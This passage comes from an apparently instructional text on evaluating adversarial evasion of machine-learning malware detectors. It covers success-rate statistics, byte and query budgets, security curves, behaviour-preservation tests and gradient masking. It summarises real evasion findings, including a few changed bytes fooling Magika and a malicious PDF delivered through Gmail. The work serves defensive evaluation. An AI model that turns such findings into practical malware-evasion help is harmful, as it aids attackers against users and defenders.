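The standard error on the right uses q, where the Wald interval uses p, so it does not vanish when p is 0 or 1. Solving for q gives the two ends of the interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends this interval for success rates of AI agents and reports that it stays close to its stated reliability with as few as three trials. If no attack succeeds, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/(n + 3.84).

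| Evasions | ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 180 of 900 (detector A) | 20% | 17.5% to 22.7% |
| 60 of 600 (detector B) | 10% | 7.8% to 12.7% |
| 18 of 90 | 20% | 13.0% to 29.4% |
| 6 of 60 | 10% | 4.7% to 20.1% |
| 559 of 559 | 100% | 99.3% to 100% |
| 1 of 53 | 1.9% | 0.3% to 9.9% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |

The ASRs of A and B are clearly different with 1,000 malicious files, but with 100 files the same percentages give overlapping intervals, and the difference could be due to chance.

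The last two rows show results that Jurečková and colleagues describe as near-total immunity. After they repeatedly trained detectors on new attacks, the evasion rate fell from 77% to 1.89% for Strab and from 96% to 0% for a family called DCRat. The improvement is real, but the percentages in the study fit test sets of 53 and 50 malicious files, and with so few files a true evasion rate of 5% would be compatible with both results.

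As with the FPR, near-copies among the files make the interval too narrow. The interval also applies only to the attack that the evaluator ran. A cleverer attack could succeed far more often, and the evaluator would not discover this by testing the same attack on more files.

### Counting changes

An ASR should also be reported with how much the attack changed each program. *PhantomCall* reports an ASR of 97% against both MalGraph, a detector that analyses the structure of a program, and SAFE+GNN, another graph-based detector. But the attack added one to three dummy functions at each altered point of a program against MalGraph, and 2,500 to 3,500 against SAFE+GNN. The success rates alone do not show this roughly thousandfold difference.

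The choice of unit depends on what the attacker can change. In spam filtering, Biggio and colleagues count the words that the attacker adds or disguises. Their filters use only the presence or absence of each word, so this count is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two equally long lists differ. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) study malicious PDF documents, where removing an object may corrupt the file but adding one is easy. They therefore allow only additions and count the keywords added. They also say that, in general, the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or cost.

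The Hamming distance is a poor fit for the bytes of a program, because files can change in length. If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a file, every later byte shifts by one, and almost every position may differ. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into the other, and here it is 1. But edit distance can also mislead, because appending a megabyte of harmless text gives a distance of about a million, even though software can append it in a single step.

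File growth is a simpler measure and matters when a mail server or scanner limits file size. Košťál and Jureček found that GAMMA, which copies sections of harmless programs into malware, evaded EMBER well but enlarged the files more than the other tools did. In the collection sorted by type, the average increase was over 1,000%. When choosing the best version of each file, they preferred those that had grown by no more than half. If none of those evaded the detector, they accepted any version up to 25 megabytes. Their ASR of 98.4% therefore applies to the looser limit, and the rate at 50% growth may be lower.

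A count of changed bytes can also be reported as a share of the whole file or of only the bytes the model reads. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on Magika, a model that Gmail used to identify an attachment's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Magika read only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. Three changed bytes are a millionth of a three-megabyte file but 0.2% of what Magika read. The first figure makes the model look absurdly fragile, but Nasr and colleagues point out that the second is in line with attacks on other models.

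### Does changing more bytes make malware easier to notice?

Limits on the number of changes an attacker may make come from research on images and text. Nasr and colleagues give two reasons for the limits in that research. First, people decide what an image shows, so a picture of a cat that has been changed too much is no longer a picture of a cat. Second, people often see the images given to the model and would notice heavy distortion.

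They argue that neither reason applies to malware. A file is malicious because of what it does, so it is still malware after 1,000 changed bytes if it behaves the same way. A change of 100 bytes is also not inherently more obvious than a change of 10. Someone who views a web page sees no difference however many bytes the attacker rewrites inside a hidden comment. Malware authors already produce many variants of the same program by encrypting it or replacing code with equivalent code.

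Nasr and colleagues report success by the number of bytes changed. Their attack eventually succeeded on every file against an undefended model, so the overall attack success rate (ASR) could not be used to tell an easy target from a hard one. Changing more of a file generally makes evasion easier, so a model that fails after a few changes is especially vulnerable. Changing just 13 bytes, while keeping the file format valid, was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files.

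Their other reason is that byte counts help to compare defences. After Google deployed a defended version, even a well-resourced attacker needed 50 bytes for a success rate of 20%. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the earlier attacker knew the model's parameters and this one did not. Retraining the model from a different random start, with no other defence, cut the success rate at 10 bytes from 90% to 35% for an attacker who had only one substitute model.

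The argument is convincing for programs, which hardly anyone reads byte by byte. It is weaker for spam and phishing, because the victim sees the result and may notice the attack if it contains too many odd words or broken images. Other software may also notice the changes. *PhantomCall* reports that simple rules about program structure caught all of its altered malware, but the rules also flagged 9.5% to 17.4% of harmless programs, far too many for practical use. Such rules detect the kind of change, which a byte count does not record. The count is best read as a measure of the model's sensitivity, and the burden on the attacker is best measured separately.

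### Queries and time

An attacker who works by trial and error has to query the detector repeatedly. This takes time, and a long series of near-identical files may attract attention. Studies usually report the average number of queries per successful evasion, which leaves out the queries made in attacks that failed.

Suppose an attack may use up to 5,000 queries per file. One file out of ten evades detection after 100 queries, and the other nine use up the limit without success. The average over successes is 100 queries. But the attacker has made 45,100 queries to get one file through, and this is the better measure of cost:

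queries per evasion = all queries, including those on failed files / number of evasions

Averages over successes also become unreliable when a defence works well, because few successes remain. Jurečková and colleagues report that their method raised the average for Strab from 31 queries to 3,118, which they describe as an increase of two orders of magnitude. The second average probably comes from a single file, since it is a whole number and the evasion rate of 1.89% fits one success among 53 files. Another file could easily have given 500 or 10,000 queries.

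A query to a neural network needs one forward pass, which computes the score, but an attacker who computes a gradient also needs a backward pass. AttackBench, the test framework that Cinà and colleagues describe, counts both kinds of pass and limits every attack to the same total. Without this limit, an attack that internally restarts several times or tunes its own settings would have an advantage over one that runs once.

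Measures of time can also leave out failed files. *PhantomCall* reports throughput, the number of evasions divided by the hours spent on the successful files. MalGuise, an older attack that it uses for comparison, has a throughput of 6 an hour against SAFE+GNN at an FPR of 0.1%, but its ASR is only 1.9%. If failed files took as long as successful ones, the attacker would get 6 × 0.019 = 0.11 evasions per hour of work, or about one every nine hours. Failures usually take longer, because the attack runs until it reaches its limit, so the true rate is probably lower.

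Attack speeds can be compared fairly only when the attacks produce the same kind of output under the same limits. SRL was the fastest attack in the comparison, with 1,352 successes an hour against MalGraph, while the fastest version of PhantomCall had 36. But SRL is a feature-space attack, so it produces no program that an attacker could send. *PhantomCall* makes a fair comparison with MalGuise, which also alters real programs and had the same limits on file growth, running time and search steps.

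### A fixed budget or the smallest change

An evaluator can fix the budget and ask how many files evade detection, or ask how small a change each file needs. If z is the original file, z′ the altered one, d the distance between them and B the budget, the two searches are

fixed budget: minimise s(φ(z′)) subject to d(z, z′) ≤ B

smallest change: minimise d(z, z′) subject to s(φ(z′)) < t

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that attacks should always use the smallest change. The idea comes from early research on image recognition, which looked for tiny changes that fooled a network in order to understand its instability, not to test its security. A real attacker who can change 100 bytes has no reason to stop at 12, and will use all 100 to get the detector's score as low as possible.

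Lowering a file's score well below the detection threshold gives the attacker a safety margin. With EMBER's threshold of 0.871, the smallest change that evades detection might leave a file at 0.87. If the vendor then lowers the threshold to 0.85, the file would be detected again. A file at 0.30 would still pass, and it would be more likely to evade a similar detector that the attacker has never tested.

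If the evaluator records the smallest change that lets each file evade detection, one search per file gives the detection rate at every budget. Suppose five malicious files need changes of 0, 3, 8, 40 and 200 bytes, where 0 means that the detector already misses the file. The detection rate is 80% without an attack, 40% at a budget of 10 bytes, 20% at 50 and zero at 200. If the evaluator reports only the mean of about 50 bytes or the median of 8, readers can't tell how many files evade detection at a given budget.

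An evaluator can calculate the detection rate at each budget from the smallest change that lets each file evade detection, but this works only if the search finds that change. Attacks on real files seldom guarantee that, so the true detection rate at each budget may be lower than the measured one. Files that never evade detection have no smallest change. The evaluator should count them as detected at every budget tested, because leaving them out would make the detector look weaker than it is.

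### Security evaluation curves

The security evaluation curve plots the detection rate under attack against the attacker's budget. It starts at the TPR without attack, and its shape shows whether detection falls gradually or suddenly as the budget grows.

Earlier studies had repeated particular attacks at increasing strength. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a 2014 journal article by Biggio and colleagues, turned this practice into a general method. The evaluator specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, then repeats the test while raising the limit on the attacker's changes. *Wild Patterns* later called the result a "security evaluation curve".

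The article's spam experiment used 20,000 e-mails in date order, the first half for training and the second for testing. Biggio and colleagues trained eight filters, combining two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes from 1,000 to 20,000 words. Both methods give each word a weight, so the best attack is easy to compute. The attacker works from the largest weight to the smallest, disguising words that suggest spam and adding words that suggest legitimate mail, until the budget runs out.

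Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well, but their performance fell at very different rates as the attacker was allowed to change more words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every budget, although all the filters had failed completely by the time the attacker could change 30 to 50 words. Performance was measured as the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 10%, which allows far more false alarms than most mail users would accept.

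In work on PDF malware first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues instead plotted the share of malware missed at a false positive rate of 0.5%, which is easier to interpret. They let the attacker add up to 50 keywords. A linear detector missed almost all malicious files after 5 to 10 additions, so a test that began at 20 would have shown that the detector failed but not how few additions were needed.

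Curves can also cross. Suppose two detectors run at the same FPR and the budget is the number of bytes the attacker may change.

| Budget in bytes | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

X is better without an attack and much better when the attacker changes 10 bytes. Y is better at 50 bytes, and at 100 it still catches half of the malware while X catches almost none. If detection rates change linearly between the measured points, the two detectors perform equally well at about 32 bytes, so the choice between them depends on whether real attackers can change more than that.

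This also happens with real detectors, including under poisoning, where the attacker's budget is the share of training data they corrupt. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of an intrusion detector. The setting that was slightly better on clean data fell behind once the attacker controlled about 1% of the training data, while the other hardly changed until that share exceeded 30%.

To rank detectors by a single number, evaluators can use the area under the curve, divided by the largest budget. With straight lines between the points, the area for X is

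[10 × (0.95 + 0.90)/2 + 40 × (0.90 + 0.30)/2 + 50 × (0.30 + 0.05)/2] / 100 = 0.42

The same calculation gives 0.565 for Y, which is higher than X's score. The normalised area is the average detection rate against attackers whose budgets are spread evenly from 0 to 100 bytes, so half of its weight is on budgets above 50 bytes, where Y's detection rate is much higher. If the evaluator had stopped at 50 bytes, X would have scored higher, with 0.665 to Y's 0.605.

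Cinà and colleagues add that the area depends on how well a model performs without an attack, so it does not isolate robustness when models start from different levels. A detector that flags 60% of malware at every budget is unaffected by the attack, yet its area of 0.60 is smaller than that of a detector that falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.35. This is not a defect for an operator, because missed malware does the same harm whether or not an attack caused the miss. But the operator also needs the range of budgets to be realistic, and the evaluator should choose that range before seeing the results and publish the whole curve along with the area.

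## Checking that a counted evasion is a real one

In the formulas above, a file counts as an evasion if its score drops below the threshold. The attacker gains something only if the altered file still runs, still does its harm and gets past any other defences protecting the victim. Evaluations that skip these checks can greatly overstate an attack's success. When Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) re-tested an earlier attack on Android malware detectors in *DroidBreaker*, its success rate against one detector fell from 84% to 48% after they left out apps that no longer behaved as before.

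### Conditions for a valid attack

Pierazzi and colleagues take the four things they want stated about every problem-space attack and turn them into conditions that an evaluator can check. T again stands for the attacker's transformations of a file z.

| Condition | What has to hold | Typical check |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Software can carry out every step of T | Build the altered file |
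| Preserved behaviour | z and T(z) give the same result in every test of a chosen set | Run both and compare |
| Plausibility | T(z) looks genuine to a human analyst | Ask experts to judge it |
| Survival of preprocessing | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every clean-up step A that the defender is likely to use | Apply the clean-up and compare |

The condition on behaviour refers to tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always do the same thing. "Preserved" therefore means that the program passed these tests, and lax tests will pass broken programs. Plausibility is the hardest condition to check automatically. Pierazzi and colleagues rely on inserting whole pieces of code from real harmless apps, which should look more natural than isolated calls whose results the program never uses.

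### Why a changed feature vector may match no program

The features x + δ that a feature-space attack finds may match no real program, as explained earlier, and even a close match usually brings extra changes with it:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Pierazzi and colleagues call η the side-effect features, which change only because the program has to remain valid. Adding a call to a function, for example, may also mean adding its parameters and the code it depends on. The attacker generally can't calculate these side effects in advance.

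Scano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a detector that adds up the weights of three features. Hiding the second feature removes a large weight from the score, but in the real app it also adds the third feature, whose weight cancels the gain. Another transformation lowers the score by 0.5 after side effects, so it is the better choice, even though it looks worse if side effects are ignored.

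Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack on a file can exist only if a feature-space attack on it exists under the same constraints. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, which is roughly true of the pixels in an image but not of programs. The feature-space success rate is therefore an upper limit on the success rate with real files, if the search finds a workable δ whenever one exists and its constraints allow everything a real attacker could do.

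An attack can change many more features than planned. Scano and colleagues re-ran the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues on the Drebin classifier. The attack planned to change an average of 5.0 features per app, but the finished apps differed from the originals in 20.7, because the tool that transplants the code also imports everything that code depends on. DroidBreaker, which makes much smaller insertions and also disguises existing code, needed to change one feature on average, as few as a pure feature-space attack. All three attacks evaded Drebin every time, so this difference can't be seen from the success rate alone.

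### Apps that install but do not work

Berger and colleagues surveyed Android attacks from 2012 to 2022 and found that most came with no test of whether the altered apps still worked. Researchers commonly assumed their changes could do no damage. Those who did test often stopped at a smoke test, which checks that the app can be rebuilt and installed, and sometimes that it starts. Pierazzi and colleagues had a better argument than most that their altered apps still worked, because they put the inserted code behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs. They also installed and started the apps on an emulator.

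Scano and colleagues use a stricter test:

- They list the security-relevant system functions that the original app can call, such as those for storage and networking.
- They run the original and the altered app for four minutes each on a real phone, because some malware behaves differently on an emulator. A program works through the app's buttons and menus in a fixed order, while a monitoring tool records the calls.
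- They reject the altered app if it crashes, if any of the inserted calls actually runs, or if a call that the original made is missing.

Scano and colleagues applied the smoke test to all altered apps and the run-time checks to a random sample. The table shows how many passed. ADE, another Android attack from 2020, could not produce any apps from the new data, so the team tested apps that its developers had released.

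| Attack | Smoke test | No errors in the log | Same calls as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100/100 | 50/50 | 46/50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| The same after one repair | 100/100 | 0/50 | 0/50 |
| The same after two repairs | 100/100 | 50/50 | 32/50 |
| ADE | 100/100 | 20/50 | 8/50 |

After one repair, every app installed but none in the sample ran. A study that relied on installation alone would have reported a 100% success rate for an attack that produced no working malware. Even after the second repair, about a third of the apps no longer made all the original calls (the paper's text gives 38 passes, its table 32). Scano and colleagues attribute this to the always-false conditions, which run even though the code behind them doesn't. Some failures may come from differences in tools or Android versions, since the apps started for Pierazzi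 and colleagues in 2020.

The test can also fail apps that the attack did not break. Of the four apps that failed in DroidBreaker, two stopped working when the researchers unpacked and repacked them without changing anything. For the other two, the monitoring tool could not record all the calls. Running repacked but otherwise unaltered apps through the same test would show how often it fails apps that the attack did not break.

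Comparing the two records can also miss damage to the malware. Malware that waits a week, or for a command from its operator, may do nothing harmful in either four-minute run. The records would then agree whether or not its harmful part still works.

### Programs that behave differently each time

A program may make different calls on two runs even if nobody has altered it. *PhantomCall*, the attack that adds dummy functions to Windows malware, allows for this by running the original twice and the altered version once in a sandbox. *PhantomCall* compares two runs x and y by the edit distance between their sequences of system calls, divided by the length of the longer sequence:

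dist(x, y) = edit distance(x, y) / max(length of x, length of y)

If the original makes 100 calls and the altered program leaves out 10 of them, the distance is 0.10. An altered program passes if its distance from the original's first run is below a threshold. Each combination of detector and false-positive rate has its own threshold, which is the 99.5th percentile of the distances between the two runs of each original.

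The semantics preservation rate is the share of evasive files that pass. It ranged from 86% to 97% over six combinations, with 211 to 300 files in each. Of the 1,706 files in total, 147 failed. In 83 of these, the altered program made fewer than 20 calls, which suggests that it stopped early or hardly started. The other 64 made enough calls but differed too much from the original. Against two of the three detectors, the most common cause was that the malware reads data from a fixed position in its own file, and the attack moves that data by inserting a new section.

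The threshold is lenient. With 300 files, only one or two pairs of original runs lie above the 99.5th percentile, so the programs that vary most between runs set the limit for all of them. A program that varies little could lose much of its behaviour and still pass. Comparing each altered program with the variation between runs of its own original would be stricter, but would need more than two runs of each original.

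The test also leaves out programs whose original made fewer than 20 calls in either run, because a few differences would produce a large distance. This is reasonable, but it can exclude many files. Of the 559 files that evaded MalConv at an FPR of 0.1%, only 211 were eligible, and 182 of them passed. If the untested files all worked, the preservation rate would be 95%, and if none did, it would be 33%. The reported 86% applies to all 559 files only if the untested ones work as often as the tested ones.

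### Success rates without the broken files

Let W be the number of evasive files that still work. With N, D and E as defined earlier,

net ASR = W / D

net detection rate under attack = (D − W) / N

The second formula counts a broken file as detected, because an attacker who noticed that it was broken would have only the original left, which the detector flags. If the evaluator tests a random sample of n evasive files and w of them work, W is approximately E × w/n.

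Detector A in the earlier example flagged 900 of 1,000 malicious files, then missed 180 of those 900 after the attack. Suppose the evaluator tests 60 of those 180 and 45 still work. W is then about 135, the ASR falls from 20% to 15%, and the detection rate under attack rises from 72% to 76.5%.

The figures below apply the same calculation to *PhantomCall* at an FPR of 0.1%, using the success rates of its greedy search. They are approximate because the paper does not break down the preservation rate by search method.

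| Detector | Raw ASR | Behaviour preserved | Net ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 100% | 86.3% of 211 | 86% |
| MalGraph | 96.8% | 90.0% of 300 | 87% |
| SAFE+GNN | 97.4% | 93.7% of 300 | 91% |

MalConv looks like the easiest target before the correction and no easier than the others after it.

Scano and colleagues correct their results in the same way. With up to 40 queries per app, DroidBreaker's success rate against Drebin falls from 94% to 86%. The rate for AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack, falls from 84% to 48%, because only 28 of 50 tested apps kept their behaviour. Because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of working apps runs from 42% to 69%, so AdvDroidZero's net rate could be from about 36% to 58%.

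Even 48% may be too high. Only 66 of 100 AdvDroidZero apps passed the smoke test, yet 42 of the 50 in the run-time sample produced no errors. That would be very unlikely if the 50 came from all 100 apps, so the sample probably came from the 66 that installed. If the raw success rate includes apps that did not install, the net rate is nearer 0.84 × 0.66 × 0.56, or 31%. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by stating how many files entered and passed each check.

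An attack's success rate also depends on whether it counts files that the attack tool fails to build. Pierazzi and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, but only over apps that their tool managed to alter. They argue that the failures came from bugs in a research prototype and not from a flaw in the method. That is a fair reason to exclude the failures when measuring how weak the detector is, since a better programmer could fix the bugs, but they should be counted when measuring what the attack can do as it stands. When Scano and colleagues re-ran the original code against Drebin, it built 4 of 100 apps. Before any test of the apps' behaviour, the success rate is therefore 100% if failed builds are excluded and 4% if they are included.

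### Changes that the defender can remove

An altered program can work perfectly and still fail as an attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) identify four questionable assumptions in evaluations, one of which is that an attack is realistic as long as the program still works. Their example is an attack that adds entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists the permissions it requests and its components. The app runs as before, but a defender can filter out such entries before they reach the model. A defender can also filter out bytes appended to parts of a Windows program that never run.

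To measure this, the evaluator cleans the altered file first and then scores it. The evasion still counts if

s(φ(A(T(z)))) < t

This is looser than Pierazzi and colleagues' condition that the clean-up must leave the file unchanged. A file that loses half of its padding and still passes the detector is a real evasion. The result depends on which clean-up steps the evaluator chooses. Unused permissions are simple to remove, but code that never runs can be very hard to find if the attacker has disguised it. An evaluation should therefore name the steps and give the success rate with and without them. If the defender doesn't clean files, the rate without cleaning describes the current risk.

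### Fooling one model inside a larger system

If a file gets past one model, another stage of the product may still catch it, or a drift monitor may flag it as unfamiliar and send it to an analyst. The study of Gmail by Nasr and colleagues shows that a model's error can be far from enough to make the whole system fail.

Magika identifies file types and does not look for malware. According to the study, Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware, then uses Magika and some older tools to choose a suitable scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type, the file may go to a scanner that is poor at judging PDFs. Nasr and colleagues mostly count an attack as successful when Magika gets the type wrong.

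| What they tested | Files | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magika alone, any bytes may change | 1,130 files of 113 types | 90% misidentified after 5 changed bytes |
| Magika alone, format must stay valid | Seven common formats | 90% misidentified after 13 changed bytes |
| Defended Magika alone, attacker lacks the secret key | 1,130 files of 113 types | 20% misidentified after 50 changed bytes |
| Gmail's full pipeline | One malicious PDF | Delivered |

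The 90% and 20% are error rates of the file-type model, and the study contains no comparable rate for Gmail as a whole. The 1,130 files came from Magika's test set, ten for each file type, so they represent file types and not malware. Nasr and colleagues checked that the files in the full-pipeline demonstration stayed malicious, but they did not check this systematically across all formats.

The demonstration also required steps beyond fooling the model. Gmail appears to send any file with a .pdf extension straight to the PDF scanner, so the researchers removed the extension. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not already detect, and altered it to fool the older file-type tools as well as Magika. The message then reached a second account they controlled. The PDF opens normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the victim might have to restore the extension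 first.

One delivery proves that the route existed but gives almost no information about how often it works. The 95% Wilson interval for one success in one attempt runs from 21% to 100%, and the researchers had picked the file for the purpose. To show that the altered bytes made the difference, an evaluator would also send the same PDF without its extension but with its original bytes, and check that Gmail blocks it.

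A success rate for the system would combine several steps:

system success rate = P(signatures miss the file) × P(file goes to the wrong scanner) × P(that scanner misses it) × P(the victim can open it)

Each probability applies to files that have passed the earlier steps. With invented values of 80%, 90%, 50% and 70%, the attack succeeds against the whole system about 25% of the time, even though it fools the file-type model 90% of the time. Multiplying rates from separate experiments is risky because the same change to a file can affect several steps. Testing complete files on the complete system avoids this problem but requires the owner's permission, which Nasr and colleagues had.

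The defence's result needs the same check. The defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, and the attacker in the test trained 512 substitute models with other keys. Some of the remaining 20% may not be due to the attacker's skill, since large numbers of random changes also cause mistakes. The result shows that the file-type model is harder to fool, but not how much more malware Gmail catches, because an attacker can still try to evade the PDF scanner directly. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to ensure that the model is no longer the weakest part of the system.

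Scano and colleagues tested commercial antivirus scanners by uploading 100 malicious apps to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through about 70 of them. They allowed the attack ten queries per app. On average, 27% of scanners flagged an original app and 13% flagged the altered one. As a control, they only signed the app again with a new certificate, which changes the file's fingerprint but not its code. That alone reduced the figure to 22%, so the attack's other changes account for 9 points of the 14-point drop.

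This percentage is a share of scanners, not of apps. The number of scanners that flagged an app fell from about 19 to about 9 on average. A phone usually has at most one scanner, so its owner would want to know how many of the 100 apps that scanner missed.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many attacks in this field follow the model's gradient. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between academics and industry, questioned whether criminals work this way. The team could not identify any attacker who did, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors.

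The usual explanation is that attackers have easier options, such as making random or simple changes until something gets through. This explanation is particularly strong for intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally cannot query a deployed detector or access its gradients, and that the features of network traffic constrain each other. It considers changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the most practical attack. Its statement that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients rests on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it does not independently confirm that work.

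A lack of known cases is limited evidence that attackers don't use gradients, because a defender who finds an evasive file usually can't tell how the attacker produced it. Gradients are also sometimes easy to obtain. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used, so anyone could have computed its gradients. The method also matters less than the result, because an attacker without gradients could, as Nasr and colleagues note, run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. If someone uses gradients to find 13 bytes that are enough for evasion, other attackers could find them without gradients, although they may need far more attempts.

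A white-box attack, which has full knowledge of the model, isn't always the strongest attack. Bostani and colleagues attacked neural networks that they had hardened by adversarial training. In most cases, the networks were less robust to EvadeDroid, which knows nothing about the model, than to a white-box attack. The two attacks can make different changes to an app, and a wider choice of changes can help an attacker more than knowing the model's parameters.

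An evaluator who wants to estimate today's losses should therefore start with low-effort, blind changes to real files and a realistic number of queries. An evaluator who claims that a defence holds against capable attackers also needs to test it against strong attacks, both with and without access to the model. Averaging the two success rates would measure neither today's losses nor resistance to capable attackers.

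## Checking that measured robustness is not the product of a weak attack

When an attack fails, the evaluator learns only that this particular attack fails. Another one might evade the detector with the same files and the same budget. For any set of permitted changes,

detection rate under the best possible attack ≤ detection rate under the attack that the evaluator ran

The measured detection rate is therefore only an upper bound on the detector's security, and a low ASR may come from a strong detector or a weak attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that a few hundred or thousand random inputs are enough to estimate a model's average accuracy. Finding its worst-case accuracy would require searching every permitted change, which is usually infeasible. Unless the model has a certified guarantee (a mathematical proof of its robustness), the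 evaluator has to rely on the best attack available. Mistakes in that attack usually make the detector look more robust than it is, because a bug, a bad setting or too few search steps leaves evasive files undiscovered.

### How defences came to look stronger than they were

In gradient masking, a defence flattens or scrambles the gradient that many attacks follow but leaves the boundary between harmless and malicious inputs where it was. Those attacks then fail to find evasive inputs, although such inputs are as close as before.

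Defensive distillation, an early defence for image classifiers, trained a network in a way that saturated its last layer and made the computed gradients vanish. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the original test on 100 images of handwritten digits. The network classified 95% of them correctly under the original attack, but only 1% when the attack instead used the values just before the last layer.

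*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences presented at one leading conference that year relied on obfuscated gradients. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for avoiding such errors, which called above all for adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) developed adaptive attacks against thirteen defences. According to Pintor and colleagues, all thirteen had appeared after the guidelines, and their robustness was still overestimated.

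### Signs that an attack has failed

Most of this history concerns image classifiers, but the checks that came out of it also apply to malware detectors. The table lists the main checks from the guidelines.

| Check | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget | ASR rises or stays level | The search is faulty |
| Remove the budget limit | ASR reaches nearly 100% | The search gets stuck |
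| Double the number of steps | ASR hardly changes | The attack stopped too early |
| Attack the model without its defence | The attack succeeds | The attack itself does not work |
| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It succeeds less often than the gradient attack | The defence masks gradients |
| Try random changes | They succeed less often than the full attack | The search misses easy evasions |

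The unlimited-budget check can mislead when applied to malware. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed by replacing it with a picture of something else. Malware has to keep working, though, and many attacks are only allowed to add features. If a detector flags every program that calls a certain function, and the malware needs that function, no additions will help. An ASR that levels off at 80% may therefore be correct. To find out, the evaluator can temporarily let the search change any feature in either direction. The search could then turn the malware's features into those of a harmless file, so failure would point to a fault in the search.

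Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into automatic indicators and applied them to an earlier attack on MalConv, the raw-byte malware detector. The attack alters the structure of Windows programs while keeping them functional. MalConv flagged all 100 original files and still flagged 26% of them after the attack. For 12% of the files, the attack software found a version that evaded MalConv, but it kept searching and returned a later version that MalConv detected. Counting these files as evasions would cut the detection rate to 14%. Even that may be too high, because the attack also failed on three of ten files when it had no budget limit.

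The four most widely used attack libraries at the time all had the same bug, returning the last version instead of the best. Other differences between libraries matter too. Cinà and colleagues scored 102 attack implementations on image classifiers by how close each came to the best result any implementation found. One attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another.

An evaluation can pass every check and still miss a better attack. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating five common signs of gradient masking as a conclusive test, since some defences mask gradients without showing these signs. Carlini and colleagues likewise call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. Failing a check is strong evidence of a problem, but passing every check rules out only some known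 problems.

### Attacking every part of the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, but Carlini and colleagues say it must be easy to replace and attackers must not be able to extract it through queries. The attack must also target the whole defence, including any steps that clean up the input or look for signs of tampering.

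Some malware detectors combine the main model with an add-on detector, a second model trained to recognise altered inputs. In the strictest configuration, the system raises an alarm if either model flags the input. An oblivious attack targets only the main model, so the add-on detector may easily catch the inputs it produces. An adaptive attack searches for changes that evade both models.

### The σ-binary study

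*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) shows how much this choice matters. It uses MalScan, a dataset of 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious. It splits the apps at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Each app is represented by 10,000 binary features, each recording whether the app contains a particular permission, function call or other element.

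Their white-box attack, σ-binary, looks for the fewest feature changes that evade the system. It minimises

L_f(x + δ) + C × L_g(x + δ) + (1/d) Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

L_f and L_g measure how far the altered features are from passing the main model and the add-on detector, and C sets the balance between the two. The last term approximates the share of the d features that the attack changed. Each fraction is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 when the change is large compared with the small constant σ.

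The study tested an undefended neural network and seven defended versions. KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN have add-on detectors. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA use adversarial training, and PAD-SMA uses both. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps per app. The table gives the FPR without attack, the ASR by number of changed features, and the ASR of an oblivious version of the attack with no limit on changes.

| System | FPR | ASR, up to 10 changes | ASR, up to 50 | ASR, no limit | Oblivious ASR, no limit |
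|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 3.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | – |
| KDE | 5.5% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 91.8% |
| DLA | 4.3% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 94.2% |
| DNN+ | 6.2% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 61.4% |
| ICNN | 10.6% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.5% | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | – |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.6% | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | – |
| PAD-SMA | 10.4% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 3.3% |

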